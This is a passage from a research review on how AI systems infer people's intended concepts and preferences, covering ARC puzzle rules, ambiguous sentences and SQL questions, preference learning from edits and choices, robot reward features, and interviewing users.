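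Other unintended rules would clearly lead to different answers. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the stack by its density, the share of its bounding box that it filled. This rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if a denser shape were at the bottom. On puzzles about stacked shapes, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts.

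The team also counted words and found that people's rules were more likely to mention objects and shapes, and the models' rules cells, rows and values. Much of this difference could arise because the models received rows of numbers while people saw pictures. People who had to work from numbers might take some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing other researchers' inference, from high scores on the same numerical puzzles, that models reason with humanlike concepts.

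A model could also solve a puzzle one way and describe another. The team therefore checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and over 90% did. This makes the written rules reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, although a rule can fit an answer without having produced it.

### A second attempt often gives a different rule

Each run produced only one rule, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a longer list would contain. The team did run each of the three models three times on a subset of 48 tasks. Each model's overall rates stayed about the same across runs, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks.

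This variation helps when the goal is a list that includes the intended rule. In a single run with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the tasks. Across all its runs on text, which used different settings, it did so at least once for 86%. Pooling the three models raised this to 95%. At least one person stated the intended rule for 99% of the tasks, though that figure pools about five classifiable rules per task.

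So the models could produce the intended rule for most of these puzzles, and part of the problem was that each run produced only one rule. But a longer list would also contain more correct-unintended rules, and the demonstrations can't eliminate those because they fit the demonstrations too. A system would still need a sensible prior or another example to choose between the rules. For the top-and-bottom puzzle, one example grid with the colours in a different order would be enough.

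### When the picture is the problem

The results were very different when the models saw the puzzles as images. Without Python, o3 solved only 5.6% of the tasks, but it solved 29.2% with Python, which let it use image-processing tools. With Python, Gemini solved 5.8% and Claude solved 6.9%.

On images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. In their grids, the models often got the size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up the colours. Counting correct grids therefore overstates how well the models find the intended concept on text and understates it on images.

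As with Berman's system, a model that tests its own rules on the images may misapply a good one and reject it. A program that reads the grid reliably would avoid that mistake.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

A partly right rule can also pass a puzzle's tests. A rule that works on nine grids out of ten passes a test of three grids 73% of the time, but a test of ten only 35% of the time. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, and uses it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test grids each. The team reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator then identified the intended concept for 97% of the puzzles.

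All the models tested have public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

The model solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles, a figure between two extremes. If it either knew a puzzle's rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, it would have solved all ten for 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%. Many of its successes must therefore have come from incomplete rules, correct rules applied unreliably, or a different guess on each grid. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids.

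Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures. For 69% of the puzzles, every one of the ten grids was solved correctly by at least one model. The study had no human participants, so it isn't known how consistently people would solve the puzzles.

The models did better on the original ConceptARC, solving an average of 54% of grids compared with 31% on the new set. The old puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them, but the new ones may also be harder. Counting puzzles show why the two sets are hard to compare. In Beger and colleagues' tests, o3 with Python beat people on these puzzles by 80% to 61%, but in ConceptARC-100 counting puzzles were among the hardest. Mondorf and colleagues suggest this may be because their puzzles draw the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar. A model's score on a concept such as "count"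 may therefore depend a good deal on how the puzzle presents it.

The team also examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. The middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B grouped the puzzles more by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the designers' concepts, so two puzzles about containment could be further apart than two that both involved recolouring. This is some evidence that the models divide up the puzzles differently from their designers, though Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the models use these groupings to find answers.

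### Putting the rule into words

A model and a person may word the same rule differently. For the middle-of-the-row puzzle, one person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input," while o3 referred to the middle element of a one-dimensional list and gave a formula for its position. Beger and colleagues counted both as the intended rule.

Qiu and colleagues found broader differences of this kind in a 2023 human study of models' rules. The rules generally differed from people's in both form and content. The models often described the pattern wordily, without the pragmatic strategies that people commonly use. These strategies rely on context, as when a speaker leaves out something the listener will obviously understand.

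Extra words can affect which hypothesis a system chooses. Under the word-count prior from the Number Game, ten unnecessary words reduce a rule's weight by a factor of about 22,000. If a proposer describes the intended concept at length and a rival concept briefly, the system could choose the rival just because its description is shorter. Rewriting every hypothesis as briefly as possible before weighting it would reduce this problem.

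A description can be tested by seeing whether someone else can use it. In their 2021 LARC project, Acquaviva and colleagues tested whether people could solve ARC puzzles from verbal instructions alone. Ahn and colleagues explain that some participants acted as describers and others as builders. If a builder succeeds, the description was clear enough for another person to use, even if a programmer would find it vague. The builder's role is similar to that of the interpreter in Qiu and colleagues' work, which must apply a rule without seeing the examples.

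A describer can successfully pass on a rule that isn't the intended one. Given the table of colour numbers, a builder could follow Gemini's sorting rule exactly and produce the same wrong grid. Conversely, a builder who shares the describer's assumptions may correctly fill the gaps in a vague rule. A system that proposes hypotheses to a user must therefore include the intended rule and word it so that the user can recognise it.

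### Averages can hide one person's concept

Ellis's 81% is compatible with Beger and colleagues' finding that models more often miss the designer's concept. Ellis measured how well weighted hypotheses matched a group's average response, while Beger and colleagues tested whether a single rule captured a particular concept. A model can match the group's average well and still leave out what some individuals have in mind.

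A model can closely predict people's average judgments even if it omits a concept that one of them holds. Suppose ten people see the number 16. Five take it to mean square numbers, four take it to mean powers of two, and one takes it to mean powers of two except 32. A model lists only "square numbers" and "powers of two" and gives them equal weight. For every number from 1 to 100 except 32, its prediction equals the share of people who would include that number. For 32, it predicts 50% when the true share is 40%. The model explains 99.8% of the variance in the averages.

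Conversely, a model may list every person's concept but weight the list badly, and so predict the group's average poorly. This is the less serious fault for a system that can ask questions, because a user's answer can correct the weights but can't add a missing hypothesis.

Ellis acknowledges that modelling a population differs from modelling one person, and he expects the population to be harder because representing everyone's ideas may take more samples. That is true of predicting averages. But when the aim is to find one person's intended concept, other people's common ideas don't help if that person's own idea is rare.

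The people in these studies were also learners, guessing at a concept that a researcher had chosen or, in the Number Game, at one that might not exist. When a system has to work out what a user means, the system is the learner and the user is the teacher. Matching human learners helps if teachers choose their examples with ordinary learners in mind, but it can also mean copying the learners' mistakes. In one of the alien-word tasks, the rule was "the largest shape, if it is also blue", but people seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead, and so did Ellis's model. The match counts in the model's favour as a prediction of human behaviour, but both the model and the people missed the rule the teacher meant.

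In a more direct test, each participant would privately choose a concept and give a few examples of it. The model would list its hypotheses, and the participant would say whether the list included the concept. Researchers could report the share of participants whose concept appeared, and look separately at those who chose unusual concepts, because an average tends to hide them.

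## Evidence from real instructions and preferences

When someone types a request or corrects a draft, no experimenter has fixed the right interpretation beforehand, so researchers need another source for it to score a model's interpretations. Some have asked linguists to write down the possible readings, some have invented preferences for a simulated user, and a few have relied on people's own judgments. The source matters because a linguist's list of readings can omit what a particular user meant.

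### Readings of ambiguous sentences

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. A sentence counts as ambiguous if choosing a different reading changes whether one sentence of the pair supports or contradicts the other. For example, "John and Anna are married" can mean that each of them is married or that they are married to each other, and only the second reading contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple". A language model wrote most of the sentences, so most had no human writer with an intended meaning. Linguistics students wrote out the readings, and the research team checked and merged their work.

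Counting only the readings that change the verdict keeps the lists short. Without such a limit, they can become absurdly long. Liu and colleagues cite a collection in which 5% of the sentences have at least 650,000 analyses each if every possible scope of words like "every" and "some" counts separately.

After seeing four worked examples, GPT-4 had to write two or three readings of a new sentence and the verdict that followed from each. Its answer counted as correct if at least two of three crowdworkers found every reading plausible and agreed with the verdicts. GPT-4 was correct on 32% of 50 examples. The linguists' own readings passed a similar test, with nine workers, about 90% of the time. The GPT-4 result is too old to show how well current models perform.

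These figures also don't measure coverage, since GPT-4 could pass with two good readings and omit a third. The judging was also lenient in some cases. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" is ambiguous because following his dreams may be the advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT only added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other. Crowdworkers could accept both, but a user who read them wouldn't learn which words were ambiguous.

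GPT-4 was also inconsistent when it was given the readings. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence could have either meaning, but also that the sentence could only have the first and that it could only have the second.

The models may have had more information about the readings than their answers showed. Liu and colleagues measured how likely a model rated text that would naturally follow each reading, given only the ambiguous sentence. In 81% of cases, FLAN-T5, an older Google model, rated the continuations of every true reading as more likely than those of a sentence with one noun swapped. Chance would be 33%. Yet crowdworkers accepted none of the readings it wrote. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found a similar gap in later models. Most did poorly when asked to identify ambiguous sentences, but simple classifiers could reliably detect the ambiguity from the models' internal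 activations. So a model may still represent a reading that it doesn't list, and better prompts or training might bring it out.

### From a question to a database query

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, trained a model to add missing interpretations of questions that a computer has to translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question is "Where are the clinics located?" The database gives each hospital's city and neighbourhood, and the test set accepts three queries.

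| Reading | Query |
|---|---|
| Which neighbourhood is each clinic in? | `SELECT neighborhood FROM hospitals WHERE name LIKE '%Clinic%'` |
| Which city is each clinic in? | `SELECT city FROM hospitals WHERE name LIKE '%Clinic%'` |
| Which neighbourhood and city is each clinic in? | `SELECT neighborhood, city FROM hospitals WHERE name LIKE '%Clinic%'` |

The question comes with no examples, so the system has no way to rule out any of the three readings. Only the user can say which one they meant.

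The method has three steps:

1. A small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, lists the readings of the question.
2. A second copy of the model, which Saparina and Lapata had trained for this job, sees the question and the list. It either adds missing readings or replies that the list covers them all.
3. A model for writing code translates each reading into SQL.

To train the second copy, they needed to know which readings the first list had missed. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is hard, so they translated the listed readings into SQL, ran the queries, and compared the results with those of the reference queries. If no listed reading produced a reference query's result, they trained the second copy to supply the reading that query represented.

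The tests used two datasets, AmbiQT and Ambrosia. Each AmbiQT question has two acceptable queries, often because the database has two columns with interchangeable names, such as "artist_name" and "performer_name". People wrote the Ambrosia questions, which have up to three readings. The table shows how often, in percent, each method found at least one acceptable query and how often it found all of them. All training used AmbiQT data.

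| Method | AmbiQT, at least one | AmbiQT, all | Ambrosia, at least one | Ambrosia, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the queries directly | 62.3 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
| The same, after training | 82.1 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
| List readings first | 81.8 | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
| List readings, then ask the model to correct its list | 77.4 | 13.9 | 65.7 | 5.9 |
| List readings, then add missing ones | 92.3 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |

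Neither measure shows how often the list contains what a user meant, but this can be estimated for AmbiQT by assuming that a user is equally likely to mean either of the two readings. The chance that the list contains the right one is then the average of the two AmbiQT columns. Adding missing readings raises it from 54% to 73%. Training the model to write queries directly also gives 73%, but that skill didn't carry over to Ambrosia. Nobody asked users what they meant, and the true figure could be higher if they mostly mean the obvious reading, which the model is likely to list first.

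When the model had to correct its own list of readings, it removed valid ones and coverage fell. As in HypoSpace, a model's evaluation of its own list was unreliable.

The low Ambrosia figures are partly due to errors by the code model that translates readings into queries. Given the dataset's human-written readings, it produced the full set of correct queries only 49% of the time. In another experiment, Saparina and Lapata trained on part of Ambrosia itself. A model that wrote queries directly then found all the correct ones for 66% of the test questions, compared with 31% for the method that adds missing readings. They found that some of the correct readings had led to wrong queries.

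The scoring doesn't penalise wrong readings. Saparina and Lapata argue that users can ignore those, which is reasonable for a list of four but less so for a list of twenty. The scoring also treats two queries as equal if they return the same results. In "List all banquet halls and conference rooms with a 200 person capacity", the capacity may apply to both kinds of room or only to the conference rooms. If every banquet hall in the database holds 200 people, the two queries return the same list until someone adds a smaller hall.

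### Preferences inferred from edits

People often show what they want by editing. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a writing assistant that infers a user's preference from their edits to its drafts and describes it in words. Unlike an ambiguous question, edits let the system test its hypothesis, because the next draft should need less editing if the description is good.

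After each user edit, the assistant asks GPT-4 which preference would best explain the changes and stores the answer with the document. For a new document, it finds the preferences stored with the most similar earlier documents, merges them into one description, and writes the draft to match. If the user then changes little, it keeps the merged description. It stores only one explanation for each edit, with no alternatives.

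GPT-4 also simulated the user. The researchers had written a preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. The assistant was given neither the preference nor the type. Across 200 documents, the best versions of the assistant reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

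Gao and colleagues judged the descriptions with a text-similarity score, counting a description as a match if it was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for the other document types. Four versions of the assistant produced matches for 48% to 57% of summaries (20% by chance) and 36% to 49% of emails (25% by chance). The test is lenient because it compares the true preference with only three or four alternatives. In both tasks, the output of the version with the most matches also needed the most editing. The results varied a lot between runs, but the score evidently doesn't identify the most useful descriptions.

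The descriptions were often partly right. For film reviews, the assistant's final description was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The user wanted concise questions and answers, but not whimsy. "Whimsical" also appeared in the descriptions for paper abstracts, so it may have spread from there when the assistant merged descriptions from similar documents.

Gao and colleagues ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven evaluators preferred the assistant's summaries to those of the best alternative method in 73% of comparisons. In the second, three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had assigned them. They left 60% of the summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the assistant had known the true preference. Neither test involved inferring a participant's own preference.

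### Principles inferred from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started from choices that real people had made between two answers from a chatbot. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and a model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for the principles:

1. For each choice, a language model proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
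2. A program groups principles that are nearly the same and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the choices, and the program counts how many it gets right and wrong.
4. The program drops principles that don't help, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the choices, and keeps the best few.

The last two steps are a filter. Without them, agreement with the original choices fell on every dataset, and it was no better than chance where those choices went against the model's own preferences. The 10% threshold can also drop a rule that a person holds firmly but that rarely applies, such as one about medical advice that affects one choice in twenty.

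The team first tested the method on choices they made up from three known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it produced often closely matched the originals, though the researchers judged this by reading them and gave no rate. Real choices have no original list to compare with, so the team could only measure how often a model that followed the method's principles made the same choices as the people.

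One experiment reversed people's choices so that the answer they had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when it used its own judgment and with 66% when it followed principles inferred from 65 other reversed choices, so the principles clearly carried information. On the original choices, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without principles as with them. High agreement on ordinary preferences is therefore weak evidence for a list of principles, since a model can reach it while ignoring the list. Agreement also depends on which model applies the principles. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed choices when it followed the same lists.

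The team also inferred personal principles for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each user's principles fitted that user's choices better than the other's. But the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested the principles on the same choices they had used to find them. If a system tried 400 irrelevant principles, each with a 50% chance of matching each choice, about eight would match at least eight of nine choices by chance.

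### Whether a principle that predicts choices was the reason for them

Even a principle that predicts a person's new choices well may not be the reason for them. Suppose someone always picks the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70 out of 100 pairs. "Choose the longer answer" would predict 70% of the choices, even though length played no part in them.

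Findeis and colleagues found that in two large datasets, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the raters may have liked long answers, taken length as a sign of effort, or found more of what they needed in the longer answers. A system that learned the principle would pad its answers, which would please the raters only under the first two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation, and that different sets of principles may explain the data equally well.

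More choices of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, just as more photographs of huskies on snow wouldn't. An experimenter could show people an answer with and without padding to see whether the padding alone changes their choice. This would show whether length influences them, but not whether they approve of that influence. A rater who discovers that she has been rewarding padding may well want the system to stop padding its answers. In that case, the principle that caused her choices isn't the one she wants the system to follow. A written list of principles at least lets her find that one and cross it out.

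### Missing features in a robot's reward

Robots that learn from demonstrations face a similar problem, and here the hypothesis space has a simple mathematical form. The robot assumes that the person is trying to maximise a reward

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ,

where each feature φ measures something about the robot's path, such as its length, and each weight θ states how much the person cares about that feature. The robot looks for weights that make the demonstrated paths probable. It can consider any combination of weights, but only for the features it has.

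Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and takes a detour around a laptop. If path length is the robot's only feature, the weight that best explains the detour favors longer paths, so the robot will also take detours on an empty table. This is a failure of realizability, because no weight on path length can represent "keep away from the laptop".

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, had a language model repair the hypothesis space itself. Their method, ALGAE, repeats this cycle:

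1. The robot finds the best weights for its current features and plans a path with them.
2. GPT-4o compares that path with the person's and names the feature most likely to explain the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code that measures the new feature, and the robot adds it to the set.
4. The robot finds new weights and plans again. If its path is now close enough to the person's, the process stops.

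The researchers decided which features mattered in each simulated task, such as distance from a stove or the angle of a coffee cup. They scored the robot's path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). When they moved the goal to a new place, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in three small grid worlds, and 0.90 in a task where a robot arm had to avoid a laptop. So GPT-4o could usually supply the missing feature when there was only one and it was fairly obvious.

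Deciding whether the robot's path was close enough was easier in the simulations than it would be in a kitchen, because the program compared the two paths using the true features, including the one the robot lacked. A real robot has no access to these features. Peng and colleagues write that ideally a person would judge whether the robot was doing what they wanted.

Adding features also can't correct a feature that is too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a successor called FLEX. Given a spoken or written correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl. In a simulated grid world, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed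 to broaden an existing one.

Both new operations involve guessing what the person meant. A concern about a laptop could generalise to "electronics" or to "things that liquid would ruin", which would include a library book. FLEX picks one without asking, and if it picks "electronics", the book may get wet. Removing a feature is also risky, because someone who shouts about a laptop may still care about the bowl. *Masked IRL* (2025) likewise uses a language model to mark which parts of a scene are relevant and to clarify ambiguous instructions. If such a model wrongly marks something as irrelevant, it removes the intended concept from the hypothesis space.

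### Asking the person

In most of these studies, the system works out the meaning without asking anyone. But in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people. The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

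GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes in one of three styles: presenting borderline cases, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions such as what draws the person to a hobby. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and for the article topic two more groups labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview, description or labels to predict their answers. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's own answer.

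Interviews generally improved predictions compared with having no information, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only on borderline cases. Interviews also beat written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions on every topic, but the difference on the moral topic could be due to chance. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing descriptions, and often less so.

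Li and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered before. Average ratings were higher for the bread and email topics than for articles, which makes sense because the borderline cases are less obvious in those two topics. The ratings are self-reported, and an issue can be new to someone without affecting any of their decisions.

The descriptions give firmer evidence that people overlook things. People who had described their taste in articles rated the completeness of their description at 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but only 3.9 after they saw the test articles. For the bread topic, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the descriptions than with no information,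 though this may be noise. So a person's statement of a rule can also fail to match their judgments, and a system shouldn't treat it as final.

An interview might also change people's preferences, especially if they haven't yet made up their minds. Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a description, and found no sign of a shift. But they compared the share of each group that said yes to each question, so they would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

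They also replaced the participants with GPT-4, which played people with invented profiles. The simulated users gave a similar ranking of the methods for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. Gao and colleagues' results therefore warrant some caution, since they come mostly from a simulated user.

GPT-4 wrote each interview question after reading the conversation so far, without keeping an explicit list of hypotheses. The study therefore shows that questions help a model predict what people want, but it can't show how often a list of hypotheses would have included what they wanted.

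### Room for an answer that isn't on the list

A system that keeps a list of hypotheses can ask a question that separates them perfectly and still miss what the person meant. Saparina and Lapata use the request "return the rating of each hotel", where "rating" could mean the number of stars or the score from guest reviews. Suppose the database also holds hygiene ratings, and the user is a health inspector who wants those. If the system asks, "Do you mean stars or guest reviews?", either answer is wrong. If it asks, "Do you mean stars?", the inspector says no, and the system wrongly concludes that she wants guest reviews.

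Adding "or something else?" easily solves this. But if a system picks questions by expected information gain, the extra option adds nothing to a question's score unless the designer reserves some probability, u, for an unlisted meaning. The AmbiQT results suggest that u can be large. If both readings are equally likely, even the best list in AmbiQT would have left out the intended one 27% of the time.

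The reserved probability should rise when the listed hypotheses explain the person's answers badly. By Bayes' rule,

P(unlisted | answers) = uL₀ / (uL₀ + (1 − u)L),

where L is the average probability that the listed hypotheses gave to the answers, and L₀ is the same average for the unlisted ones. With u = 0.2, L = 0.1 and L₀ = 0.4, the probability of an unlisted meaning rises from 20% to 50%. The weak point is L₀, since nobody can average over hypotheses that nobody has written. A designer has to guess it, or estimate u directly from how often earlier users chose "something else".

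Recent work on robots still tends to assume that the list of candidate features is complete. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) presents a robot that detects which features the demonstrations left unclear and asks about them, but someone must already have supplied the candidates. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' shopping assistant likewise had no way to represent a customer who wanted something the shop didn't stock. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is less restrictive. The robot states in words what it infers the person prefers, and the person can reply with any new demonstration. But the robot still interprets the demonstration with its existing features, so it would need something like ALGAE to use a reply that none of them explains.

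"None of these" also works only if people choose it, and they may instead accept a reading that is nearly right. Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers which rewrites of a sentence were possible interpretations of it, and included a decoy made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. The workers accepted the decoys 47% of the time. Some decoys were probably faithful paraphrases, so not all of these acceptances were mistakes, but people may well approve a hypothesis that is slightly wrong. Showing them a case where the hypothesis gives a surprising result would make the error easier to notice.

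An open question, such as "Which rating do you need, and what is it for?", avoids suggesting an answer. The inspector can say that she is checking hygiene. Open questions take more effort to answer, and the system has to interpret the reply, which may also be ambiguous. A system could ask one before showing the person any hypotheses, and another whenever someone answers "none of these". The proposer can then use the reply to write a new list.
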